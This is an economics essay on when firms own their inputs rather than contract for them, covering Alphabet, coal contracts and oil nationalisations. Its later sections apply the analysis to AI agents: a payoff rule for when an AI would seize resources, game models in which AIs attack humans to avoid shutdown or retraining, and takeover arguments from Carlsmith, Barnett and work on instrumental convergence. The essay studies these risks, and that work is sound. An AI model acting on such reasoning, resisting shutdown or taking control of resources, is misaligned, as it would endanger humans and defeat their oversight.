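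Alphabet has tried to limit one drawback of ownership by keeping Intersect separate, with its own name and its founder, Sheldon Kimber, in charge. This resembles Williamson's selective intervention and has the same weakness, since Alphabet can still overrule Kimber at any time.

### Contracts that give some control

Google continued to rely on contracts after buying Intersect. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet reported commitments much larger than the price of Intersect.

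| Arrangement | Amount (billion dollars) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term agreements for components, energy and content | 707.0 | Components and content mostly through 2030, energy up to 2054 |
| Leases that have not yet started, mainly for data centres | 85.2 | 1 to 26 years |
| Guarantees of other companies' data centre payments | up to 43.8 | Up to 15 years, with a right to take over leases after a default |
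| Guarantees for power equipment | up to 7.6 | Alphabet may receive certain assets if it has to pay |
| Purchase of Intersect | 5.9 | Ownership |

The amounts are not strictly comparable, because the agreements spread payments over many years and Alphabet may never have to pay on the guarantees. Even so, Alphabet secures most of its inputs by contract and gets only a small part through a developer it owns.

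Alphabet's energy agreements run for 2 to 26 years. Most are take-or-pay contracts, like US Steel's lease, under which Alphabet must pay a substantial fee if it leaves early. These terms mainly protect the supplier. Alphabet does not disclose what it would receive if a plant opened late, which is the risk that Peterson Corio emphasised.

The guarantees are closer to control. Some support other companies' purchases of power equipment with long delivery times, so Alphabet bears part of the risk of an investment made for its benefit. Others cover payments that companies owe on data centres. If one of those companies defaults, Alphabet can take over its lease and use or sublet the building. Alphabet therefore has a right to control the data centre when that matters most to it, without buying the building or running it before then. Its exposure under the guarantees rose from 16.9 billion dollars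 to 43.8 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Reserving chips in advance

Most of the 707 billion dollars is for long-term supply agreements, which reserve future capacity to produce Alphabet's data-centre equipment and other components. Alphabet does not give separate figures for processors and memory chips, both of which servers need. It designs some of its own AI processors, called TPUs, so it controls the design of an important input but contracts for the capacity to make its equipment.

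The theory offers some reasons for this split. A chip factory that serves many customers can pool their demand. A buyer that built its own factory may not have the skills to run it, just as Ford lacked the skills to grow rubber. A design can also be specific to one company even when the factory that makes the chip is not, so the company has more reason to control the design than the factory.

Reserving capacity protects Alphabet in a shortage only if its suppliers keep their promises when others offer more. It may also leave less for other buyers, as in Bolton and Whinston's model, even if Alphabet has no wish to hurt them. To tell whether Alphabet has such a wish, one would need to know whether the agreements are exclusive and whether it reserves much more than it uses, but Alphabet discloses neither. Its spending on capacity is consistent with fear of a shortage, but would look much the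 same if the company also wanted to keep that capacity from rivals.

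## What studies across many firms find

Alphabet's accounts do not establish why it reserved so much capacity, and any one company's choices may be unusual. Economists can compare hundreds of transactions to check whether control is more common where the theory predicts it. The best-known comparison of this kind concerns American coal.

### Longer contracts for coal

Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied the duration of 277 contracts between coal suppliers and power companies. He inferred how specialised their investments were partly from whether the plant was beside the mine and partly from the region that supplied the coal. Bresnahan and Levin explain that region matters because power companies in the East could easily turn to several suppliers, while those in the West had fewer options.

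Joskow studied the length of contracts between coal mines and power companies, because few power companies owned their mines. Contracts were longer where specialised investments mattered more. They were relatively short in the East, while those in the West could last fifteen years or more. His data therefore show that buyers and sellers exposed by such investments wanted protection, and that they usually got it from a long contract.

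A long contract is risky because the market value of coal can move far from the contract price over fifteen years. When coal prices fell in the mid-1980s, power companies had a reason to get out of expensive contracts. Kozhevnikova and Lange report in *Determinants of Contract Duration* that Joskow later concluded that mines and plants preferred to keep to their contracts rather than renegotiate them, break them or go to court. Long contracts seem to have worked as a substitute for ownership in this industry.

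*The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin* (Kerkvliet and Shogren, 2001) looked at 89 contracts for Wyoming coal. Contracts were longer where mines had made specialised investments in their reserves and where power companies had built generating units for that particular coal. Contrary to the theory, mines that had dedicated more of their capacity to one buyer signed shorter contracts. Partners that had dealt with each other before also signed shorter contracts, perhaps because they trusted each other enough not to need a long written commitment.

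The East and the West differ in more than the number of mines, which weakens comparisons between them. Changes in the law provide a better test because they altered how much plants depended on particular mines. In 1980 the Staggers Act largely freed railways to set their own prices and choose their routes, which made it easier for a plant to buy from a distant mine. In 1990 Congress let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Many plants then began to blend different coals or switch between them, so they depended less on coal that matched the original design of their boilers.

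Kozhevnikova and Lange studied 1,914 coal contracts signed before 1999 and found that contracts became shorter as spot markets opened and regulation changed, although plants at the mouth of a mine still signed longer ones. *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* puts the average length at about 14 years in the early 1980s and 8 years in the 1990s. Changes in regulation may not explain all of that decline, because coal was also getting cheaper.

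Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, tried to isolate the effect of the 1990 law using difference-in-differences. For example, if contracts shortened by five years at plants the law affected and by two years at comparable plants it did not, the estimated effect of the law would be a three-year reduction. Kacker found wide support for the theory's predictions about how specialised investment shapes contracts. This makes it harder to argue that the link in coal is a coincidence of geography, but it concerns contract terms, not the decision to buy a mine.

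### Counting the results

*Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) reviews other studies, mainly from economics, that look directly at ownership. The table counts the separate results the review lists for each condition. An effect is treated as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Condition | Results | Significantly more ownership | No significant effect | Significantly less ownership |
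|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset specificity | 25 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Complexity | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

(The remaining result on complexity is U-shaped. The row on uncertainty covers only backward integration.)

Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of this evidence overwhelming. Macher and Richman (2008), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, surveyed a wider literature that included law, politics, agriculture and health. They found considerable support for many of the theory's central claims, but also lingering problems of theory and method. The 25 results on specificity need some discounting, though, because they come from only 18 studies and journals are more likely to publish significant findings.

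The support also varies with the kind of specificity. It is strongest for specialised skills and knowledge, where six of seven results point significantly towards ownership. It is weakest for location, even though a plant beside a mine is the textbook example of specificity. Only one of the three results on location is significant, and it comes from Joskow's earlier work on coal.

Masten's 1984 study of an aerospace project with nearly two thousand inputs shows how large the effect can be. Masten called an input specific if the main contractor was its only user, and asked the procurement team which inputs were complex. Bresnahan and Levin report that the contractor made over 90 per cent of the inputs that were both specific and complex, and less than 1 per cent of those that were neither.

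Shipping shows the same contrast. General-purpose ships can carry grain, so grain sellers hire them on the spot market. Iron ore needs specialised ships and is traded between few mines and few steelmakers. Pirrong found that steelmakers either owned shipping subsidiaries or hired ships for long periods, typically under contracts signed before the ship was built.

### Uncertainty points both ways

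All four significant results on uncertainty in the table favour ownership. One of the studies behind them, by Lieberman, is also among the few that address the fear of a shortage. He found that chemical companies were more likely to make an input themselves if sales of that input fluctuated for reasons unrelated to the companies' own sales. Other customers may then take the supply just when a company needs it. Fluctuations in the companies' own sales had no significant effect, which is consistent with Carlton's argument that firms make what they are sure to use and buy the rest.

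Studies of retailing find the opposite. Lafontaine and Slade report that companies are more likely to use franchisees, who own their outlets and sell under the company's brand, in riskier markets. Unpredictable demand makes stock and staff harder to manage, and a franchisee who keeps the profit has more reason to manage them well than a hired manager does. Uncertainty therefore seems to make companies more likely to take control when a supplier might not adjust, but less likely to when success depends on the judgement of whoever runs the outlet.

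### Whose investment matters

A count of results on specificity does not test the property-rights theory, because that theory makes no general prediction about specificity. Lafontaine and Slade set out a simple version, based on work by Michael Whinston. If an investment of size i costs i²/2, each side chooses

investment = ½ × (return per unit if the two sides trade + return per unit if they fall out)

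Ownership affects only what the buyer's investment would be worth if the buyer and supplier fell out. Suppose each unit of that investment adds 10 to their joint gains. If they fell out, each unit would be worth 6 to a buyer that owned the source and 2 to one that did not. The buyer invests 8 units if it owns the source and 6 if it does not, so ownership raises the net gain from its investment from 42 to 48.

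If the two firms stop working together, each unit of investment is worth 6 to the supplier if it kept the source, but only 2 if it sold it. When each unit adds 8 to the firms' joint gains, the supplier's weaker incentive to invest reduces the value of a takeover by 4, leaving a net gain of 2. When each unit adds 14, the weaker incentive reduces the value by 10, leaving a net loss of 4. The theory predicts that the firms will stay separate in the second case, where Williamson would think a takeover more likely.

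Few economists have tested this prediction. Acemoglu and colleagues came close with a study of British manufacturing that used research spending as a sign of whose investment matters. Ownership was more common where buyers did more research and less common where suppliers did. Lafontaine and Slade think this strongly supports the property-rights theory.

Evidence from retailing also gives the property-rights theory some support. Chains own fewer of their outlets where the operator's effort matters more. Bresnahan and Levin describe Shepard's study of petrol stations in Massachusetts, which found that oil companies were less likely to own stations that offered repairs or full service. But an ordinary theory of incentives predicts this too, since a station operator works harder when he keeps the profit. In dealings between manufacturers and their suppliers, Lafontaine and Slade find little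 support for the property-rights theory where its predictions differ from those of Williamson's theory.

### What ownership changes

Most of these studies cover only who owns what. A strong link between specificity and ownership would be of little practical interest if owning a source made no difference to how people ran it. A few studies measure how much difference ownership makes.

Forbes and Lederman studied large American airlines, which own some of the regional carriers that fly their shorter routes and contract with others. When a storm disrupts the schedule, the large airline may want to delay or rearrange regional flights to protect the rest of its network, but an independent carrier has little reason to care. Bresnahan and Levin report that airlines were more likely to use carriers they owned on routes with worse weather and on routes more closely tied to the network. The carriers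 they owned also had fewer delays, especially in bad weather.

This is some of the best evidence that ownership helps firms adapt, because airlines can't choose the weather and the study covers each step from the cause of the problem to the ownership decision to the outcome. Forbes and Lederman suggest that airlines don't own all their regional carriers because contracts keep regional staff at a distance from the large airlines' powerful unions.

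Better information does not clearly favour either acquiring control of inputs or contracting for them. Baker and Hubbard studied the spread of on-board computers in American trucks. The computers tracked each truck's location, which helped companies match trucks with loads and so favoured employing the drivers. They also made it easier to check how a driver treated the vehicle and spent his time, which made contracts with independent drivers safer.

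In *Vertical Integration, Supplier Behavior, and Quality Upgrading among Exporters* (2020), Hansman and colleagues found another reason for control among Peruvian fishmeal manufacturers, who bought fishing boats to improve quality. Good fishmeal needs fresh fish, but a boat's crew has to choose between catching more fish and keeping its catch in good condition. Manufacturers bought more boats when the market paid a larger premium for quality, and boats took better care of the fish once a manufacturer owned them. When weather and the supply of boats happened to push a manufacturer towards using its own fleet, a higher share of its fishmeal was good quality. Owning the boats gave manufacturers control over how crews did the work, which is hard to write into a contract that pays by weight.

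Contracts also protect less where courts are slow. Boehm and Oberfield's *Misallocation in the Market for Inputs*, also from 2020, compared manufacturing plants across Indian states. In industries that rely on customised inputs, plants in states with more congested courts spent less on outside inputs and appeared to do more of the work themselves. This pattern was weaker in industries that use standard inputs.

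The theory needs both specificity and incomplete contracts, so economists should test them together. Lafontaine and Slade found only a couple of studies that did, including Masten's, and both supported the theory. The Indian comparison helps to fill this gap. Indian states with slow courts may differ from the others in other ways, but those differences could produce the same result only if they affected customised inputs more than standard ones.

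### Owning the source without using it

All this work assumes that companies use the sources they own. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) tested this with shipment records from American plants whose owners also had plants further down the production chain. Among plants with at least the median number of recorded shipments, 45.5 per cent sent nothing to their owner's other plants along the chain. The median plant sent them 0.2 per cent of its output, and 0.3 per cent of plants sent them everything.

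The result depends somewhat on how one identifies an internal shipment. The main method counts a shipment as internal if its destination shares a postal code with one of the firm's plants. Counting every shipment to a county where the firm has such a plant raises the median to 7.2 per cent, but also includes deliveries to other buyers nearby. Even on this broader measure, about a quarter of the plants made no internal shipments.

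Atalay and his co-authors suggest that firms often own linked plants to share management and know-how. This fits General Motors' interest in the Fisher brothers and Google's interest in Intersect's team. It fits less well with the simple explanation that a steelmaker buys a mine to get the ore. It also means that what a company owns is a poor guide to where its inputs come from.

This result is limited because it measures only the share of a source's output that stays inside the firm. A large mine could meet all its owner's needs with 5 per cent of its ore. Some plants in the sample also worked mainly for their owners, with one in twenty sending at least 59.5 per cent of its output to others in the firm. An owner may also value a rarely used source as a backup in a shortage, which shipments in ordinary years would not show. Studies like Masten's are less open to this objection because they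 record whether the company made each input.

### Why the statistics may mislead

Firms partly choose how specific their assets are. A carmaker that already makes a part in-house has no reason to keep it compatible with other companies' cars, so ownership can cause specificity as well as result from it. This would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. Studies can also understate the effect of hold-up, because a buyer that fears it may choose standard equipment and keep trading, and would then look in the data like a firm that never faced the risk.

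Firms also change other decisions when they change ownership. Lafontaine and Slade note that oil companies that take over a petrol station from an independent dealer often convert it to self-service at the same time. A study that treats self-service as the cause of the takeover may have cause and effect reversed, or may miss something that caused both.

The measures are rough. Masten's study, like an earlier one by Monteverde and Teece on car parts, treated an input as specific if only one company used it. Bresnahan and Levin object that the number of users can depend on the scale of production. If a part is cheap to make only in large batches, several companies will buy the same version, and it will count as unspecific even if a single supplier makes it and could force worse terms on all of them. Engineering complexity is a poor guide to how hard a contract is to write, since computers are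 complex and most firms readily buy them.

Data that leave out failed firms can also mislead. Suppose that, of 100 firms with specialised inputs, half own the source and half rely on contracts. If half of those with contracts go out of business before anyone collects data, two-thirds of the survivors will be owners. The data would then overstate how many firms originally chose ownership.

Even a real effect may be of little use for forecasting. Suppose firms own the source of 12 per cent of 5,000 specialised inputs and 10 per cent of 5,000 standard ones. The difference is statistically significant, with a t-statistic of about 3, but the best guess for any particular input, specialised or standard, is still that the firm buys it. Masten's gap between 90 per cent and 1 per cent would change the guess, but it comes from a single project. Bresnahan and Levin complain that very few studies estimate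 what firms lose by choosing the wrong arrangement, and that most look at borderline cases, where the choice may matter least.

Joskow (2010), in *Vertical Integration*, judged the support for Williamson's theory substantial but observed that economists have studied how markets fail much more than the strengths and weaknesses of running things in-house. It is therefore easier to tell when a buyer is exposed to a supplier than when ownership would be worse than that exposure.

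Joskow found surprisingly little systematic work on foreclosure. One study he reviewed, by Vita, found that laws restricting refiners from owning petrol stations raised the retail price by 2.6 cents a gallon, which suggests that refiners' ownership of stations had been making petrol cheaper. Rosengren and Meehan examined the share prices of independent rivals when other firms announced vertical mergers. They expected a rise if the mergers softened competition, and found none. However, their test would not detect the kind of foreclosure that people suspected in US Steel's ore lease, which would have lowered rivals' share prices.

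### Ranking the conditions

The conditions below appear in order of how strong the evidence is that they lead firms to seek control, strongest first. A condition can rank low because few economists have tested it, not because they have refuted it.

1. Specialised investment with few alternative partners. The results come from many industries and survive some tests based on changes in the law, but the response is often a long contract.
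2. Contracts that are hard to write or enforce. Complexity has a good record, and the Indian and Peruvian studies add better evidence of cause, mostly for inputs that are specialised or whose quality is hard to check.
3. A need to coordinate quickly when plans change. The airline studies are unusually convincing but cover one industry.
4. A buyer whose own investment matters more than the supplier's. The British results fit well, but there are few direct tests.
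5. Uncertainty by itself. It goes with more ownership of suppliers and less ownership of shops, so it predicts little until one knows who has to adapt.
6. Fear of a shortage. Lieberman's chemical companies support it, and cases such as Ford's rubber plantations show that it can move firms, but few studies separate it from other kinds of uncertainty.
7. A wish to keep the input from rivals. Some integrated firms do disadvantage their competitors, but there is little evidence that this is why most firms integrate.

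## When an agent can take an input without consent

The studies of firms leave out taking inputs without consent, because companies can usually count on courts and police to protect what they own. That protection is weaker against a government, and it might fail altogether against an AI agent that could resist law enforcement.

### A rule for when taking pays

An agent that considers taking an input has to compare a gamble with what it would get by continuing to trade. Taking pays when

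pV − (1 − p)F − C > T

Here p is the chance of success, and V is what the input is worth to the agent if the agent holds it outright. F is what the agent loses if the attempt fails, and C is the cost of trying, which it bears either way. T is the value to the agent of continued trade, minus what it pays for the input.

If V is 100, F is 50, C is 10 and continued trade is worth 40, the chance of success must exceed 0.67. If trade is worth 70, the chance must exceed 0.87. Doubling the loss on failure to 100, with trade still worth 40, raises the required chance only from 0.67 to 0.75, because a penalty deters little when the agent expects to succeed. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for a real agent, but the rule shows how much each one matters.

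An agent that nobody will trade with has a T of zero, so in the same example a 40 per cent chance of success is enough. If it also expects others to destroy it whatever it does, failure brings no extra loss, so F is zero too and any chance above 10 per cent makes the attempt worthwhile.

The rule leaves out the holder's loss, so a steelmaker might seize a mine for a gain of 5 even if the owner loses 50. Both could do better by making a deal, but only if each trusted the other to keep it.

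### States that seized oil fields

Governments have often faced this choice with foreign oil and mining companies. Once a company has drilled, it cannot move its wells to another country, so the government, which also controls the courts, can demand more than it did at first. The economist Raymond Vernon called this kind of hold-up the "obsolescing bargain".

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, studied nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The pattern also holds within countries over time, so it is not merely due to some countries having both weak institutions and a habit of seizing property.

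An article on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, counts 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Most happened in the 1970s, when oil was expensive, and they almost stopped when the price fell in the following decades. Governments began nationalising again when prices recovered. In December 2006, for example, Shell had to sell a controlling stake in the Sakhalin-2 field to Gazprom, Russia's national gas monopoly, after a state environmental agency threatened to withdraw its licence. Because Shell sold under threat, this is closer to taking than to trade.

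High oil prices tempt a government to seize oil fields, though it could collect much of the gain through a tax that rises with the price. The oil company would then still have a reason to invest, and the country would still benefit from its skills. Past seizures reduced output and national income. Guriev and his co-authors explain that a company cannot hold a government to such a tax agreement, because the government is both a party to it and its enforcer. Only the hope of future revenue stops the government from seizing the field.

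That hope is weakest during a boom. A government that seizes a field on its own territory usually succeeds, so p is close to 1 and the decision depends on whether V − C exceeds T. If a field is worth 100, seizing it costs 10 and continued trade is worth 95, the government leaves the company alone, because seizure would net only 90. If a boom raises the value of the field to 130 but the value of trade only to 105, because the price will probably fall again, seizure would net 120 and becomes worthwhile. Guriev and colleagues show that this can happen even though nationalisation is inefficient, so a large joint gain from trade does not guarantee that agents will trade.

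Weak institutions plausibly matter because a ruler whom nobody can check may spend the proceeds now and leave the losses to a successor. But institutions can be weak in more than one way. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) uses a voting model to show that competition for votes and constraints on officeholders may have very different effects on the risk of expropriation.

Before the late 1960s, governments that expropriated foreign investors also risked military action by the investors' home countries. Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, argue that the fading of this threat allowed expropriations to increase after 1968. But they also cite Stephen Kobrin's finding that governments expropriated fewer than 5 per cent of foreign-owned firms in developing countries between 1960 and 1976.

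One reason may be that oil companies changed how they invested. With a colleague, Toews and Troya-Martinez examined 3,494 oil and gas projects belonging to seven large companies. Among those that started producing after the mid-1970s, projects in countries with weak institutions took about two years longer to reach two-thirds of their 35-year output. Investment and tax payments also came later. A company that builds in stages leaves less to seize at any one time and more of the government's revenue still to come. In the first illustration, where trade is worth 40, a government would gain nothing by seizing a quarter-built project worth 25, even if the seizure were certain to succeed.

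The gap appeared only after 1968, which supports the link with expropriation, although projects in badly governed countries might be slow for other reasons. Toews and Troya-Martinez estimate that these protective delays cost the average country with weak institutions about 120 million dollars a year. They find that the gap closes about 20 years after a company starts working in a country.

These results concern oil and gas. Mines are just as hard to move, and some governments nationalised bauxite mines in the 1970s, but prices and institutions may have different effects there.

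### Why humans and AI systems might attack each other

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply similar reasoning to AI systems that are moderately powerful, can anticipate what others will do, and have somewhat different goals from humans. Humans can simply control a weaker system, while a much stronger one could overpower humanity at little risk to itself. Law can make a difference only between these extremes, a range Salib and Goldstein think is wide.

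Under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. Replacement or retraining would stop the system from achieving its present goals, so it has a reason to resist. It can expect the police and the government to help the company, so it could end up in conflict with everyone. Both sides have a reason to make any attack decisive, because an opponent that survives may strike back.

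The model reduces this to two players, humans and AIs, who each choose whether to attack. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including humans shutting an AI system down. The payoffs are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

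If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by also holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

This result depends on the assumption that a lone attacker does better than it would in peace. If a lone attack earned 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer not to attack a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

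Threatening AIs with punishment would not help here, because a system that already expects deletion has little more to lose. A right not to be shut down looks more promising. Suppose such a right gives obedient AIs 1,500 instead of 0 when humans exploit them, and leaves humans with 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight, which would give them 1,000, and humans would rather exploit the AIs than leave them alone, which would give humans 3,000.

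This peace is fragile. If a lone attack earns 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AIs from attacking. They would then have less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so no transfer satisfies both sides. The right is also hard to believe in, because every gain it gives the AIs is a loss for humans, who could later withdraw the right.

### How contracts could make trade better than attack

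Unlike a right not to be shut down, a contract can benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Without enforcement, each party would be tempted to take what the other provided and give nothing back. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a trade that both parties honour is worth 3 to each, while cheating an honest partner is worth 5. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, cheating is worth only 2, so both honour the trade.

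Humans and AIs could not prevent a conflict by signing a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left in which to sue. But courts can enforce a series of smaller contracts, such as contracts for individual vaccines. AIs would also need property rights, because otherwise anyone could confiscate the computing power they earned. And they would need the right to sue over deliberate harm, since a human who could legally destroy an AI could dictate the terms of any deal.

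An attack worth 5,000 yields far more than a single trade worth 3, but it ends all future trade. If the two sides keep trading, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace then yields more than any attack.

They set aside the fact that agents may value later gains less, and add that accounting for it would generally just require more trades. But more trades are not always enough. As with the informal promises between firms discussed earlier, let d be the weight an agent gives to the next trade compared with the present one. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is 0.999, even an endless series is worth only 3,000.

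The condition is harder to meet when the two sides trade less often. With one trade a day, it holds if the agent discounts next year by no more than about 20 per cent, but with one trade a week the limit is about 3 per cent. The AI agent in the earlier example, which has a 30 per cent chance of being shut down each year, would fail in either case. Secure rights could help by giving the agent a longer future.

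The model also assumes that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000, whatever it earned before, so an agent that attacks effectively loses all its past gains from trade. A real agent would probably keep many of them, as humans would keep a vaccine they had already received. It would therefore compare an attack with the trades still to come, which T measures in the taking rule. Even 1,667 past trades would then not make peace secure, because future trade would have to remain valuable enough at every point.

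Even when trade is worth more than attack, mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, each side must be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will be peaceful for peace to be its better choice. If trade is worth 14,000, 10 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights early would build this confidence, because humans would be giving up something valuable while they could still dominate the AIs.

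They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings suggest that commerce can change how people treat rivals, but the groups involved were roughly equal in ability and could not copy themselves.

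### Promises and growing power

An AI that keeps a bargain today might have no reason to keep it after it becomes more powerful. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this problem using a standard model of why states fight. War destroys resources, so both sides should prefer some peaceful division, but they may be unable to guarantee that the division will last.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent from war, so an equal split is better for both. But if the AIs' chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent in a few years, they could then expect 72 per cent from war and would accept nothing less, which leaves humans with at most 28. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight now for an expected 40. The AIs could promise to keep to the equal split,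 but nothing would force them to keep that promise.

Salib and Goldstein reply that trade increases total resources. If humans expect 28 per cent later, peace is better for them as long as trade increases the total by more than 43 per cent. But 28 per cent is the most they could hope for. If the AIs left them only the 8 per cent they could expect from war, the total would have to grow more than fivefold. Fast growth in AI power could therefore undermine peace even if it also made everyone richer.

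Goldstein adds that humans and AIs may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and neither side has fought such a war before. Under the taking rule, an agent acts on its own estimate of p, so an overconfident agent may attack when it should trade. His proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on their growth.

Rights could make the problem worse by letting AIs earn money and spend it on weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore pair the rights with duties to stay out of these markets, to improve their own abilities only under human oversight, and to disclose how they use computing power. Fines would start to deter AIs once they had property to lose. Humans could also make an attack less attractive, for instance by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to seize control.

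These measures might slow a shift in power, but they work only while humans can still detect and punish violations. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would at worst postpone a conflict that would happen anyway. That follows from their model, in which AIs without rights always attack. If humans could keep such systems under control for years without granting them rights, granting rights might create a new danger.

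### What humans would have to sell

Peace through trade also requires that humans keep something AIs want. They could sell land and other resources, but only once. After that they would have to sell their labour, perhaps to AIs that do every job better.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the theory of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, losing 500 dollars in earnings. An accountant needs an hour but charges only 300 dollars, so she hires him even though she is faster. Similarly, an AI that could maintain its own computers might pay humans to do it, to free its scarce processors for something more valuable. The more it can achieve with those processors, the more it gains by hiring humans.

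The argument fails if humans use up the resource AIs are short of. Suppose a repair takes one unit of energy when a robot does it and three when a human does, counting the human's food and heating. An AI that is short of energy will use the robot. If it has plenty of energy but too few chips, it may prefer the human, who needs no chips. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They hope that a powerful AI would instead find new sources, such as fusion, and then run short of chips.

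Even where comparative advantage holds, it shows only that trading is better than not trading. The lawyer saves 200 dollars by hiring the accountant, but whether she would gain more by robbing him depends on what he owns and whether she would be caught. AIs that defeated humans could also use the humans' land and energy to run more AIs, which might do the humans' former work better. Trade protects humans only if T exceeds the net value of taking.

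### Conquest or peaceful accumulation

Conquest could be enormously valuable, since the winner might permanently control most of the world's resources. If a successful attack in Salib and Goldstein's model were worth 50,000 instead of 5,000, d would have to exceed 0.99994 for trade to be better. A patient agent may be more dangerous in this respect, because it places more value on permanent control as well as on future trade.

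The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that an AI would usually still do better by accumulating resources peacefully. Commenting on Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he argued that an AI has to weigh the risks and losses of violent takeover against what it could gain lawfully. War uses up resources and might fail, and even planning a war is risky because someone may discover the plan. An AI with unusual skills could instead earn high wages and buy what it wanted, whatever its goals were.

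Barnett accepts that war becomes easier as AIs grow stronger, but points out that its benefits may also shrink. If AIs could lawfully acquire 95 per cent of all resources, conquest would bring them only the last 5 per cent. With V at 100, C at 10 and T at 95, attacking would be a mistake even if it were certain to succeed. He also doubts that AIs would act as a single group. Many competing AIs would own property and expect newer systems to overtake them, so they would have a reason to defend laws that protect the weak.

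One answer is that what the AIs would lose by fighting (C) might fall faster than what they would gain. If C dropped to 2 in this example and success were certain, conquest would be worth 98 to the AIs and peace only 95. Humans could prevent the attack by giving up another 3 per cent, but they would then keep just 2. In general, humans can bargain for no more than the AIs would lose by fighting. That may be less than humans need to live on, so a negotiated peace could still be a disaster for most people.

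An AI may also take an input because it expects to be replaced soon. If its developer will probably replace it within a year, it cannot count on decades of wages. If it has an advantage that it will soon lose, it may risk trying to take the input rather than accept a safe income. Secure property and a longer life would weaken this motive, but humans would have to grant them before such a system existed.

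Humans might also confiscate what AIs had earned. Salib and Goldstein think this is unlikely, because governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that their property becomes worthless, even though those companies cannot vote. The history of oil is less reassuring, since governments seized fields when the fields were valuable and institutions were weak. If AIs quickly acquired most of a country's capital, that capital would also be very valuable to seize. If the AIs expected confiscation, T would fall, and they might attack first.

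Carlsmith also treats the decision as a comparison, which depends on an AI's chance of success, what it would have to do along the way, and its best alternative to going rogue. He is most worried about AIs that could take over very easily and in many different ways. He sees no equally simple argument that weaker systems would seek power in harmful ways, only a list of difficulties that become more serious as takeover becomes easier. This is close to Barnett's position for systems with a low p, but the two disagree about how much a system with a high p would gain by taking over.

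Barnett concedes that his argument does not cover a lawful and peaceful transfer of control. An AI agent could buy one data centre or power company after another, each from a willing seller, and end up controlling as much as a conqueror would. The more profitable trade was, the faster this could happen.

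## What carries over from firms to AI agents

An AI agent would buy one data centre after another only if it expected to do better by controlling them than by renting computers from someone else. Resources help firms with almost any goal, yet most firms buy most of what they use from suppliers they don't control. So the usefulness of resources is not enough reason to assume, as people who worry about power-seeking often do, that an AI agent would expect to do better with control.

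### The argument from instrumental convergence

Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the argument its best-known form. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paperclips will each get further if they keep running, keep their goals and have more money, energy and computing power. Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things whatever they ultimately wanted. Training might not remove the tendency. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that gaining power often leads to results that developers reward, so punishing the cases they notice could teach an agent to seek power in ways they don't notice.

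Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or keep running and then settle in any of three others. If each of the four states is equally likely to be the one it values most, it does better to keep running in three cases out of four. To generalise this, they took any assignment of values to states and shuffled it in every possible way. If one action offers all the options of another under different labels, plus others, it is the best choice in at least as many shuffles as the other action. They also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

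The theorem does not determine how an agent should get its resources. Suppose an agent has a million dollars and needs computing power. If it buys chips, it can run them or resell them at a loss. If it rents by the hour, it can still spend the remaining money on chips next month, or on electricity or legal advice. An agent that wants to keep its options open should rent. But if only one company rents out suitable computers and might cut the agent off, owning chips may keep more options open than holding cash. An agent can therefore need computing power, and want power in general, without having a reason to own a data centre. Whether it has such a reason depends on conditions that economists have studied in firms, such as the number of suppliers and whether contracts are honoured.

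### What the critics dispute and concede

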